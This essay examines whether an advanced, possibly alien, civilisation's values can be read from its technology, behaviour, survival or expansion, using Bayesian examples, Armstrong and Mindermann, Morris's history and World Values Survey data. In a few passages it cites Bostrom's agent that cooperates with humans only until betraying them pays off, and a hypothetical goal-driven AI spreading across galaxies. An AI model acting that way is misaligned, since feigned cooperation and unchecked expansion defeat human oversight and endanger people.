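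*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand with so little visible effect that seeing no frontier would be only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. If so, astronomers' observations are better evidence that conspicuous civilisations are rare than that expansionist ones are.

### Reading values from conduct

The more widely civilisations share instrumental goals, the easier it is to predict their behaviour and the harder it is to infer their values from it. Suppose we think a civilisation is equally likely to be benevolent, indifferent or hostile, and then see it mining asteroids and building defences. If 80% of benevolent civilisations would do this, along with 90% of indifferent ones and 90% of hostile ones, the probability that it is benevolent falls only from 33% to 31%.

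Behaviour is more informative when it requires a sacrifice and doesn't serve the usual instrumental goals. A civilisation might leave a valuable planet untouched because primitive creatures live there. If 60% of benevolent civilisations would do so, but only 5% of indifferent ones and 5% of hostile ones, we should now be 86% confident that this civilisation is benevolent. But Lane's watchers would also leave the planet alone, at least until its inhabitants became dangerous. If half of all indifferent and hostile civilisations behaved like the watchers, we should be only 38% confident.

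Years of good behaviour might not reveal a civilisation's values either. Bostrom warns that an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with humans as long as this led to more digits. If destroying humanity later became a way to produce more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

Even if we could watch a civilisation for ever, we couldn't infer its values from its behaviour without making assumptions about how rational it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for agents in general, although it was written about machines that try to learn what humans want. A man who loses every game of chess he plays may be a bad player who wants to win, or a good player who wants to lose.

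Armstrong and Mindermann call an agent's complete rule for acting its *policy*, π. They split this into a *reward function*, R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns those wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. An observer who knows π can predict everything the agent will do, but can't rule out any set of preferences. Whatever the policy and the reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore what the agent wants and always produce π.

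The natural response is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Given any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats every reward as its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. An agent that wants the opposite of R and is perfectly wrong about how to get it will behave exactly like one that wants R and pursues it well. Describing the reversed agent takes only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is nearly as simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the agent wants nothing and happens to follow π. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof, because simplicity depends on the language used for the description. But only a strange language would make the sensible explanation clearly the simplest.

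Building starships shows that a civilisation is good at getting what it wants only if we assume that it wanted starships. A civilisation that hated space travel and always acted against its own wishes would build them too. Nobody would take that explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because of an assumption we bring to the evidence. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that humans share many such assumptions. We don't know how reliable they would be for another species, or for a whole civilisation, whose factions may push it into things that none of them wants.

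If we assume that a civilisation is rational, we can in principle infer its preferences by watching it in enough different situations. But these have to be situations where different goals lead to different actions. A civilisation that wants paperclips and one that wants cathedrals may both spend a million years building mines, power stations and defences, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart until they start making paperclips or cathedrals.

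## Whether survival selects for peaceful civilisations

A civilisation's age might be a better guide to its values than its conduct. The survival filter is the argument that no civilisation can live for long with very powerful technology unless it has given up aggression. The astronomer Carl Sagan was its best-known advocate. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined species after species discovering science and quickly gaining the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive this "time of perils", while others perish.

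In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, the science-fiction writer David Brin gives a blunter version of Sagan's view, that species that did not cure their aggressive tendencies would wipe themselves out. Brin thinks Sagan had clear political and moral motives, since he was also warning humanity about nuclear war. The filter also had a scientific use, because it lowered the number of civilisations that astronomers should expect to find and so helped to explain why they hadn't found any.

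Sagan and William Newman made a related appeal to prudence in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983), a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler had argued that self-replicating probes would fill the galaxy so quickly that their absence from our solar system means nobody is out there to send them. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Sagan and Newman thought a wise civilisation would never build such probes, because a mutated one might destroy its makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. They also defended a model of slow settlement, according to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), in which only well-populated planets send out ships and each civilisation eventually stops founding colonies.

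A prudent civilisation is not necessarily kind. In a letter to the New York Times that January, reprinted in The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* (1983), Sagan wrote that we do not know aliens' motives. He reassured readers on other grounds, for example that aliens who wanted to eat human flesh would find it much cheaper to synthesise the proteins at home.

Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, which sends messages to the stars, argues that any civilisation that answers will be old. In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if civilisations typically lasted only about 100 years, as long as humans have had radio, before destroying themselves or turning inward, two of them would almost never exist at the same time. A rough calculation supports him. If two civilisations each last 100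 years and begin at random times in a 13-billion-year period, the chance that they overlap is about 200 in 13 billion, or one in 65 million. If one of them lasts a million years, the chance rises to about one in 13,000.

This is a good reason to expect that any civilisation we hear from will be much older than ours. The conclusion that it will also be friendly depends on the survival filter. Tarter draws that conclusion, and in HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI* she adds that surviving so long and limiting a population would require evolutionary trends towards cooperation.

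*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) uses the term "assumed benevolence" for the view that sending messages would probably benefit humanity. Those who hold the opposite view, "precautionary malevolence", expect net harm and support a moratorium. Vakoch also argues that, whatever aliens' values are, our radio and television signals have already revealed our presence. Sagan was more cautious about transmitting. He thought that ours was probably the youngest civilisation in the galaxy with radio astronomy, and that it was appropriate for us to listen and leave the broadcasting to older civilisations.

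### How much survival tells us

The strength of the filter depends on how much more dangerous aggression is, and for how long. Suppose an aggressive civilisation has a 1% chance of destroying itself in each century, and a peaceful one a 0.1% chance. If the risk per century is h, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

The table starts with equal numbers of each type. The risks are invented.

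| Time at risk | Aggressive civilisations that survive | Peaceful civilisations that survive | Peaceful share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| 100 centuries | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.004% | 37% | 99.99% |

If the danger never ends, the optimists have a strong case. An aggressive civilisation would last 10,000 years on average and a peaceful one 100,000, so if both types arose equally often, there would be about ten peaceful civilisations for every aggressive one at any given time. But if the danger ends after 1,000 years, survival hardly favours peaceful civilisations, and learning that a civilisation has survived raises the probability that it is peaceful only from 50% to 52%.

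Settling other worlds might end the danger of self-destruction. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, accept that a civilisation on one planet may well destroy itself, but argue that the risk lasts only for the short time in which it could also destroy all its colonies. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would survive a war on Earth and could repopulate the planet. Colonies around other stars would survive even a war between planets. The expansion can then continue without the home world, as long as colonies usually send out new ships before they die out.

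Nobody knows how long the dangerous period lasts. Wiley guesses that a civilisation could build self-replicating probes within about 200 to 500 years of its technological take-off, which would make 10 centuries a generous estimate. Aggressive civilisations might also be quicker to leave. If they settled other stars after 5 centuries and peaceful ones waited 50 centuries, about 95% of each type would survive, and the filter would favour neither.

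Borisenko argues that settling other stars does not end the danger, because a civilisation that can reach them can also fight its own former colonies. On this account, the home planet loses control of its colonies almost immediately. The settlers then evolve to be better at expansion than those who stayed, until the home planet could no longer win a war against a typical colony. It can survive only by joining a network of cooperating civilisations that defend one another. Borisenko adds that even if a tendency to cooperate arose at random, like a gene, rather than through foresight, the civilisations that had it would outlast the others.

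If Borisenko is right, aggressive civilisations stay at risk and the lower rows of the table apply. But distance could protect them as well. Wright and colleagues consider a fleet of self-replicating machines built to rid the galaxy of life, and point out that colonies on the far side would have millions of years to advance before it arrived. A distant aggressor would likewise have time to advance before a peaceful alliance could reach and punish it.

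### Fast growers and slow growers

Arguments that aliens should already be here usually assume that they would spread exponentially, as humans have on Earth. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest that no civilisation can keep this up. Those that grow too fast collapse, and those that last have either always grown slowly or slowed down in time. Their example of collapse is Easter Island, where they think resource depletion contributed to a large fall in population, though later genetic evidence has cast doubt on this. Their example of restraint is the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are as intelligent as anyone else but have not expanded exponentially.

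Baum and colleagues infer that the surviving civilisations may be less violent, because sustainable human populations tend to protect their ecosystems and a civilisation that manages its own resources well has little need of ours. But they note that some people protect an ecosystem for its own sake, while others only want to go on using it. A civilisation with only the second motive could look after its own planet for a million years and still give no weight to life on Earth. They also allow for a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it sustainably can and might destroy us in the process.

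Exponential growth certainly has to end. Humanity's energy supply has been doubling about every 30 years, and Wright and colleagues calculate that at this rate it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth within about 400 years. Other stars would not help for long. Wiley discusses a calculation by Colin McInnes, in which a civilisation fills a sphere of radius r. To keep its population density constant while the population grows by a fraction g each year, the sphere's volume has to grow by g as well, so its surface must move outwards at a speed of

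rg / 3.

The required expansion speed reaches the speed of light, c, when the sphere's radius is r = 3c/g, where g is the annual growth rate. For growth of 1% a year, the limit is 300 light years, and a civilisation that starts with a sphere the size of Earth reaches it in about 8,000 years. With a more realistic top speed of 5% of c, Wiley puts the limit at 15 light years, and only 52 stars are within that distance.

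But growth can slow down without a collapse. McInnes himself describes a civilisation that could fill the galaxy in a few million years by growing quickly at its frontier while keeping its population stable everywhere else. Wright and colleagues find that settlers would occupy the whole galaxy within a billion years if every colony launched just one ship every 10,000 years, at about the speed of our space probes, even if the populations of established colonies never grew. So a civilisation can live sustainably on every planet it owns and still want more.

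One colony's collapse would not necessarily bring down the others either. Wiley notes that Easter Island's troubles did not spread to the rest of Polynesia, partly because the islanders had cut down the trees they needed for ocean-going canoes. A failing colony might likewise lose its starships. Haqq-Misra and Baum are cautious about their own proposal and accept that the limits to growth may lie far beyond a single planet.

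### What a survivor needs

To survive, a civilisation needs some way of stopping its members from using their most dangerous technology on one another. Compassion might do this, but so might a treaty between rivals who hate each other, or a police state. If a tolerant federation, a world dictatorship indifferent to outsiders, and a single superintelligence hostile to them each had a 0.1% risk of destroying itself per century, each would have about a 90% chance of lasting 100 centuries. Survival would then be no evidence about which of the three we had met.

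Brin gives a reason to doubt that the dictatorship would develop spaceflight. In nearly all human societies with agriculture and metal, a few families came to rule everyone else and suppressed competition. He suspects that this happens on other planets too, and that the rulers never allow spaceflight because they fear change. If so, the filter's survivors would include many stable tyrannies, few of which would have starships.

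That argument works best for tyrannies that arise before the technology. Brin also thinks that open societies are unstable, because in every generation some people try to turn them back into hierarchies. A society could therefore become advanced while open and then fall to a dictator, much as Lemieux's reader suggested. But Wright and colleagues write that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not control colonies so far away that a signal takes longer than a lifetime to arrive. A superintelligence might get round this limit by sending out copies of itself.

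A civilisation can also be peaceful at home and still harm outsiders. Even the benevolent network that Borisenko describes has a motive to settle empty habitable planets nearby, because hostile civilisations might evolve on them. Settling such a planet could also prevent a harmless species from evolving there.

A civilisation's technology may outlast the values that helped it survive. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) considers an accident in which someone switches on a self-improving AI with too few safeguards and a primitive goal, such as "maximize performance". The AI expands beyond its solar system and galaxy because its goal gives it no reason to stop. Distant astronomers might mistake the result for a civilisation that had survived its time of perils, even if the AI's careful and peaceful makers were long dead.

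In the paper that Sagan and Newman criticised, Tipler had already conceded that probes might mutate, but argued that engineers could build them so that any faulty copy would fail to work. Wiley supports this by comparing probes with cells. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star, whereas a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Machines designed with foresight should copy themselves even more reliably. Probes could therefore plausibly keep the same goal for a very long time, whether or not that goal was well chosen.

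### Selection for expansion

Wiley draws the opposite lesson from Haqq-Misra and Baum's example. The rapidly expanding civilisation of the West, not the !Kung San, took over much of the Earth, and he sees in this "natural selection favoring expanding civilizations". A few centuries of Western expansion can't show that such growth lasts, so the example is better evidence about which civilisations spread than about which survive. In space, though, spreading may be the best way to survive. A peaceful civilisation that stayed on one planet and faced a 0.1% risk of extinction per century would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. An aggressive one whose danger ended after 10 centuries would have a 90% chance of getting through them.

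A civilisation may expand without being very keen to. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) considers one that occupies a galaxy and has self-replicating spacecraft that require few resources. It would spread further if the inhabitants of just one of its 100 billion solar systems had even the mildest preference for doing so.

Wiley makes a similar point with a model by Geoffrey Landis, in which some colonies found new colonies and others never do. If each colony has six neighbours and a one in three chance of being the expanding type, expansion eventually stops because non-expanding colonies surround all the expanding ones. When Wiley lets colonies occasionally switch between the two types, expansion always restarts and eventually reaches every site, however rarely they switch. An advanced civilisation could therefore be uninterested in expansion for most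 of its history and still spread.

*Against the Empire* (2008) calls the belief that advanced survivors will probably colonise the galaxy an "unsupported dogma", and suggests that they are more likely to resemble compact city-states. Its main evidence is that astronomers see no Type III civilisations in our cosmic neighbourhood. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* also accepts that aggressive expansion must be rare to fit what we observe. But we would see no galactic empires whether advanced civilisations stayed at home or none existed nearby.

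Selection for expansion need not favour cruelty, because kindness towards other species would hardly slow a civilisation's spread unless life is common. Suppose careless settlers settle any planet they can, and each of their colonies founds two more every generation. Considerate settlers leave inhabited planets alone, so if one planet in ten is inhabited, each of their colonies founds only 1.8 on average. After 20 generations, the newest generation contains about 1,050,000 careless colonies and 127,000 considerate ones. If only one planet in a thousand is inhabited, each considerate colony founds 1.998 on average, and the considerate settlers end up just 2% behind.

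### Would interstellar travellers have to be socialist?

Some writers have used the survival filter to predict an alien civilisation's politics. Gittlitz and Pein (2022) took opposite sides in *Are Aliens Who Visit Earth Likely to Be Socialist?*, published in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. Gittlitz, who argued that they are likely to be socialist, had written a book about the Posadists, a communist sect from Argentina who believed that flying saucer pilots had come to help humanity overcome capitalism. Their leader, J. Posadas, argued in 1968 that beings able to travel hundreds of light years must have an "infinitely superior" form of social organisation, without internal struggle.

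Gittlitz finds a more respectable version in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), which Sagan wrote with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky. They argued that some civilisations would destroy themselves, while many others would reach a lasting harmony with nature and join a community of like-minded societies. In the Soviet edition, Shklovsky added that a society built on Marxist ideals would overcome the destructive tendencies of capitalism. Sagan did not go that far, but he thought humanity would have to move beyond the political divisions of the 20th century. Brin recalls that Soviet dogma required any advanced aliens to be altruistic and socialist.

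Gittlitz concludes that aliens will be socialist because humans would have to be socialist to cross the galaxy. Lemieux was equally sure that starflight requires free markets. Gittlitz's argument holds only if capitalism destroys every civilisation that keeps it and socialism is the only alternative that lasts. Even if the first claim were true, the second would not follow, since a dictatorship or a ruling machine might also last.

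Corey Pein, who took the other side, finds some merit in the idea that survivors of the nuclear age must have learned to cooperate, and doubts that they would be preoccupied with quarterly profits. But he denies that technology dictates political outcomes. He cites Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States, and Elon Musk as evidence that space travel does not get rid of the political right. These examples are weaker than they look, because they concern who can build rockets, while Gittlitz's claim is about who can live with such technology for thousands of years.

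Pein's better argument is that socialism is a human idea that grew out of our biology and history. He asks what labour would mean to aliens with unlimited free energy, and whether they would have jobs at all. In a society where nobody worked for anyone else, it would be hard to say who the workers and the capitalists were. If visitors came in peace and proposed that everyone share, Pein expects people would call them socialists anyway.

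## What human history and values surveys show

Humans are the only technological species anyone has studied, so arguments about advanced civilisations tend to draw on human history. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015), a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, argues that in the long run a society's values depend on how its people get their energy. This resembles the claim that a civilisation's values follow from its place on Kardashev's scale, except that Morris counts the energy each person uses, while Kardashev counted a civilisation's total power.

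### Energy and values over 20,000 years

Morris describes three broad systems of values that have succeeded one another over the past 20,000 years. He concentrates on attitudes to hierarchy and violence, though he suspects that other values would show similar patterns. The rough figures in this table come from a LessWrong review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. (A megajoule, or MJ, is about 240 kilocalories.)

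| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | about 20 MJ | 20 to 150 MJ | about 500 MJ in rich countries |
| Attitude to hierarchy | mostly against | strongly in favour | mostly against |
| Attitude to violence | fairly tolerant | less tolerant | very intolerant |
| Chance of a violent death | about 10% | about 5% | 1–2% in the 20th century, including wars |

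The forager figure is especially uncertain. Ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and modern foragers may not be typical because they live on land that farmers didn't want. Averages also hide large differences between societies. In Poland during the Second World War, the chance of a violent death was about 20%, twice the forager rate. The !Kung San, whom Haqq-Misra and Baum cited as an example of restraint, had a murder rate close to Detroit's at the height of its crack epidemic, so a society can limit its growth without being peaceful.

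Morris attributes the pattern to competition between societies. In 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, a podcast interview, he says nobody could have run Louis XIV's France like a Kalahari foraging band. Foragers have to keep moving, so they can't accumulate much, and bands that share tend to do better. Farmers stay in one place and need irrigation, roads and ports. Such work can be organised in several ways, but command from above historically prevailed. Industrial societies then gained by drawing on more people's talents. Letting women into the workforce, for example, roughly doubled the supply of labour.

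People come to believe sincerely in the values that their way of life rewards. Morris thinks both foragers and farmers care about fairness, but foragers take it to mean treating everyone the same, while farmers take it to mean treating people according to their rank. He first encountered farming values in 1982, on a dig in the Greek village of Assiros, when an old man riding a donkey told a student that his wife, who was walking beside him under a heavy sack, wasn't riding because she didn't have a donkey.

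If Morris is right, technology affects values, but not in a single direction. Acceptance of violence has fallen throughout, while acceptance of hierarchy rose and then fell. Someone in 1700 who knew only about foragers and farmers might have concluded that hierarchy increases with technology, and expected an industrial civilisation to have even more powerful kings. We could make the same mistake by extending the trend of the last 300 years. Morris expects the values we now hold dearest to stop being useful fairly soon, as people find new ways of capturing energy.

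The decline in violence is mostly a change in how members of a society treat one another, so it supports the optimists less than its persistence through both transitions suggests. Societies' ability to kill outsiders has grown enormously over the same period, and by 1986 there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Governments have since cut that number by roughly 90%, but humans have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, which is too short to test the survival filter.

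### Objections to Morris

In *Fueling Value Change*, a review for the Great Transition Initiative, Brent Ranalli (2016) points out, among other historical problems, that Morris leaves out people who lived by herding. He notes that their values often included toughness, loyalty, honour and belligerence, and that mounted herders took power over farming societies in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. Many farming societies therefore had at least two sets of values, with a warrior class much keener on violence and hierarchy than the farmers it ruled. Morris acknowledges the omission but thinks it matters little. It matters more for our question, because outsiders who met such a society would have dealt mainly with the warriors.

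Trading cities such as classical Athens and medieval Venice are another difficulty, because they belonged to the farming age but held values that in some ways resembled modern ones. Morris replies that they support his theory, because trade brought them extra energy. Athens, for example, imported potash from Egypt, and Venice imported spices. Ranalli doubts that importing spices would make people egalitarian. He thinks a simpler explanation is that commerce rewards individual initiative and requires laws that merchants can rely on, however much energy a city uses. If he is right, an observer who knew only a civilisation's energy supply would miss what shapes its values.

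Morris and Ranalli also disagree about slavery. Morris calls forced labour "functionally necessary" to farming societies above a certain level of energy use. He argues that most families with enough land preferred to farm it themselves, and few employers could produce a large enough surplus to attract them with wages, so landowners and rulers turned to violence, which was cheap. Ranalli answers that slavery was neither necessary nor universal. He argues that if an extra worker adds little to a farm's harvest, it makes sense to employ fewer workers. He sees slavery as a power relationship that economics alone can't explain. A commenter on the LessWrong review adds that slavery faded in much of medieval Europe long before industry, and that religious campaigners later turned Britain against it within about 50 years.

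Morris can accept some of this, because he says that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's choices, not that it determines what kind of society they have. Industrial countries faced similar trade-offs in the 20th century but made decisions in two very different ways. Liberal democracies spread decisions widely, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union centralised them. The democracies have done better so far, but a visitor to an industrial country in 1940 could have found either system.

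The economist Alberto Bisin questions whether Morris has shown cause and effect at all. As a statistical test, Morris compared how traditional or secular a country's values are with the share of its economy that lies outside farming. According to Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, this share accounts for only 24% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.24). Someone who used it to guess a country's score would typically be wrong by

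√(1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.87

times as much as someone who always guessed the average. The errors shrink by only 13%.

Even this weak relationship comes mostly from a few countries where farming still makes up more than a fifth of the economy and values tend to be traditional. Values vary widely among more industrial countries. Bisin infers that economic development may help to produce secular values but is far from enough on its own. He also thinks the causation could run the other way, since hard work, patience and openness to invention may have helped England to industrialise. An observer could still infer something about values from technology, but perhaps only about the values of the people who developed it.

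Competition is also a weaker guide to the values of a civilisation that has no competitors. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Morris, suggested that a modern Australia that barred women from work would become poorer but probably wouldn't be invaded. Morris disagreed that the pressure had weakened, because people can see what they are missing and most eventually change course. A post-Singularity mind that ran everything would have no richer neighbour to compare itself with, so Morris's theory gives little reason to expect its values to fit its technology.

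### Values held and values worth holding

Korsgaard was one of four commentators on the lectures behind Morris's book. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard 2015), she distinguishes the values a society holds from real moral values, the ones it ought to hold. A farming society may approve of slavery, but that doesn't make slavery right. Morris rejects the distinction. He thinks the only values are those humans evolved to have, in the forms they take in different societies.

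To predict how a civilisation will behave, we need to know only which values it holds. But optimists usually claim that technology improves values as well as changing them, and Morris's history can't support this without a standard of improvement independent of what each age finds useful. Korsgaard thinks there is such a standard, and if she is right, values may have improved over the last 300 years. On Morris's view, industrial people prefer industrial values for much the same reason that farmers preferred theirs.

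The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that the long movement towards liberal values is evidence that people are discovering moral truths. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) quotes a reply from Hanson, the economist behind the model of grabby civilisations, who says that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is closely related to wealth. Richer countries score higher on this factor, countries' scores rise as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in wealth bring unusual jumps in the score. This explains much of the liberal trend without any moral discovery. However, wealth might also give people the leisure and education to discover moral truths, so the trend alone isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

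### Human sacrifice and social rank

Human sacrifice provides a more precise test of whether a complex society has to be kind. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Nature, 2016), Joseph Watts, Russell Gray and colleagues compared 93 Austronesian cultures, whose peoples descend from seafarers who spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. The researchers sorted the cultures by how unequal they were and how easily people could change their rank.

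Forty of the 93 cultures had practised human sacrifice. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Dark Side of Religion* reports the practice in 5 of the 20 egalitarian cultures (25%), 17 of the 46 moderately unequal ones (37%) and 18 of the 27 most unequal ones (67%). The victims were usually of low status, such as slaves or captives, and priests or chiefs usually ordered the killing.

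These rates don't show which came first, so the researchers used languages to reconstruct how the cultures were related, much as biologists build a family tree of species. They then tested which sequence of changes best explained the cultures at the tips of the tree. They concluded that sacrifice helped to keep unequal societies unequal, probably by frightening everyone else. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, was sceptical about using the evolution of languages for this purpose, according to Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?*

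The study measures inequality, not technology, and a quarter of the egalitarian cultures also practised sacrifice. But strict ranks may have made large projects easier to organise, which is roughly what Morris says about farming. If so, some societies became more capable partly because their rulers were cruel.

### Wealth, security and self-expression

The best-known theory about the present day comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. They argue that people who grow up poor or in danger put survival first, and tend to value obedience, tradition and loyalty to their own group. People who grow up secure take survival for granted, so they give more weight to freedom, tolerance and choosing their own way of life, which Inglehart and Welzel call *self-expression values*. The idea draws on Abraham Maslow's theory that people attend to their higher needs once they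 have met their basic ones. Welzel adds that wealth and security encourage self-expression values, which then encourage democracy.

In Inglehart's account, people form their basic values when they are young, so the values of a country that becomes rich change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

The theory offers a possible reason for optimism about extraterrestrials. An advanced civilisation would presumably be secure and wealthy, so it might also be tolerant. But tolerating a neighbour's divorce is very different from caring about another species. Rich countries run most of the world's largest factory farms, so their growing tolerance has not extended to all the animals they control. A wealthy civilisation might also feel insecure, especially if it believed the dark forest hypothesis.

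### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey, an international project that asks representative samples of people about their beliefs, can be used to test whether countries' values are becoming more similar as technology spreads. Between 1981 and 2022 it interviewed 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. Forty of its questions about values appeared in all seven rounds.

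The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, whereas they should have moved closer together if modern technology led everyone towards the same values. The spread between countries grew most, by 141%, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. It grew by 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Countries were most likely to diverge on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. They showed no clear tendency to diverge on questions that distinguish religious from secular outlooks.

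Australia and Pakistan are a good example:

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australians were originally more likely than Pakistanis to value obedience in children, but by the latest survey they were much less likely to. Attitudes to divorce moved in the same direction in both countries, but about six times as far in Australia. Support for individual freedom rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa.

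The divergence also appears among 33 countries that took part in the survey in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, so it is not simply the result of adding more unusual countries over time. The differences between these countries' values grew from the 1990s to the 2000s but did not change significantly after that, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

Throughout the four decades, countries with similar incomes per person tended to give similar answers, and income was the strongest predictor of how alike two countries' values were. Neighbouring countries' values have also become more alike, with the standardised effect of distance on similarity rising from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. An observer guessing a country's values today would therefore do best to consider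 its location and religion as well as its wealth.

Richer countries also tend to have more *distinctive* values, meaning that their average answers lie further from the world's median. This link is clear in Europe but not statistically significant in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong illustrate how countries can grow rich together and still diverge in their values. Income per person roughly doubled in both between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Over the same period, the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

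One explanation is that wealth strengthens the values a society already holds. Europe and its former settler colonies had long traditions of individual rights, and their people used new wealth to extend them. Growing power may have encouraged other societies to reaffirm their own traditions. If this is right, an observer can infer something about a civilisation's values from its technology only if they also know its history, and we wouldn't know the history of an alien civilisation.

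Inglehart and Welzel can reasonably answer that if every country followed the same path but some started earlier, their values would first diverge and later converge. Hong Kong was much poorer than Canada in the 1960s, so many of its older residents formed their values in harder conditions, and comparing the two places because their incomes were equal in 2020 isn't fair. Forty years may be too short to tell a delay from a permanent difference. Pakistan is harder to explain as a delay, because its people moved in the opposite direction and came to value obedience more.

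The survey records what people think now, so it can't show what they would think after the long reflection that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. But it is evidence against the simpler idea that having the same phones, medicines and power stations is enough to make people's values converge.

### Disagreement within countries

A national average can also hide sharp disagreement. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used the same survey to test whether people within a country agree more as it becomes richer. He measured disagreement by the standard deviation of their answers in up to 339 combinations of country and survey round, controlling for income inequality, population and survey date.

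People in poorer countries disagree more with each other about economic policy, gender equality and immigration. People in richer countries disagree more about personal choices such as abortion and divorce, because they divide into liberals and conservatives, while most people in poorer countries are conservative on these issues. Rigoli had set out several theories in advance. One predicts more disagreement in poor countries, because they are in the middle of a disruptive transition. Another predicts more in rich countries, because a complex economy gives people more varied lives. Neither fits all the results. A third theory, that people shift from arguing about money to arguing about social questions as they get richer, doesn't either, because gender equality and immigration are social questions and people in poorer countries disagree more about them.

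Even the divide between old and young varies with a country's wealth. Older people were more favourable to inequality and free markets than younger people in the richest group of countries, but in the poorest group older people were more favourable to equality and state intervention.

So even if we could predict an advanced civilisation's average values from its wealth, few of its members might actually hold them.

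### Columbus and other unequal encounters

The surveys cover how people think they should live, but hardly touch on how a strong society treats a weak one, which was Stephen Hawking's worry. In a 2010 Discovery Channel documentary, he compared a visit by aliens to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which turned out badly for the people already there. He imagined that the visitors might have used up their own planet's resources and become nomads, looking for worlds to conquer and colonise. He argued that we need only look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might become something we wouldn't want to meet.

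History shows that better technology doesn't necessarily make people kinder. Within days of landing in 1492, Columbus wrote that fifty men could subdue the islanders and make them do whatever the Spanish wanted. His successors forced the Taíno of Hispaniola to mine gold and grow food. But the Spanish had particular motives, including gold, land, labour, converts and titles. Their power let them pursue these aims but did not create them.

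Columbus sailed in 1492 with three ships and about 90 men. In 1405, the Chinese admiral Zheng He set out with more than 27,000 men on the first of seven expeditions that eventually reached East Africa. Their purpose was to impress foreign rulers and collect tribute, and in 1411 Zheng He's forces captured a king in Sri Lanka. But the expeditions founded no overseas empire, and the Ming court ended them in the 1430s. Judging by the size of the fleets, one would have expected China, rather than Spain, to build an overseas empire.

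A catastrophe does not require a large technological gap, either. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, shared recent ancestors with the Māori and had a strict custom against killing. In 1835, about 900 Māori arrived with guns on a European ship. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, decided to keep their custom and offer peace. The newcomers killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 were left. The destruction of this peaceful society suggests that values that work well in isolation may not survive contact with outsiders.

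Disease makes it hard to infer conquerors' motives from the results of conquest, because a high death toll can come from cruelty, disease or both. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and much of the population, as it would have done whatever the Spanish wanted. The conquest also depended on tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. In Hispaniola, though, most historians think the Taíno population had already fallen steeply by the time smallpox arrived in 1518, because of forced labour, hunger, violence and probably earlier infections.

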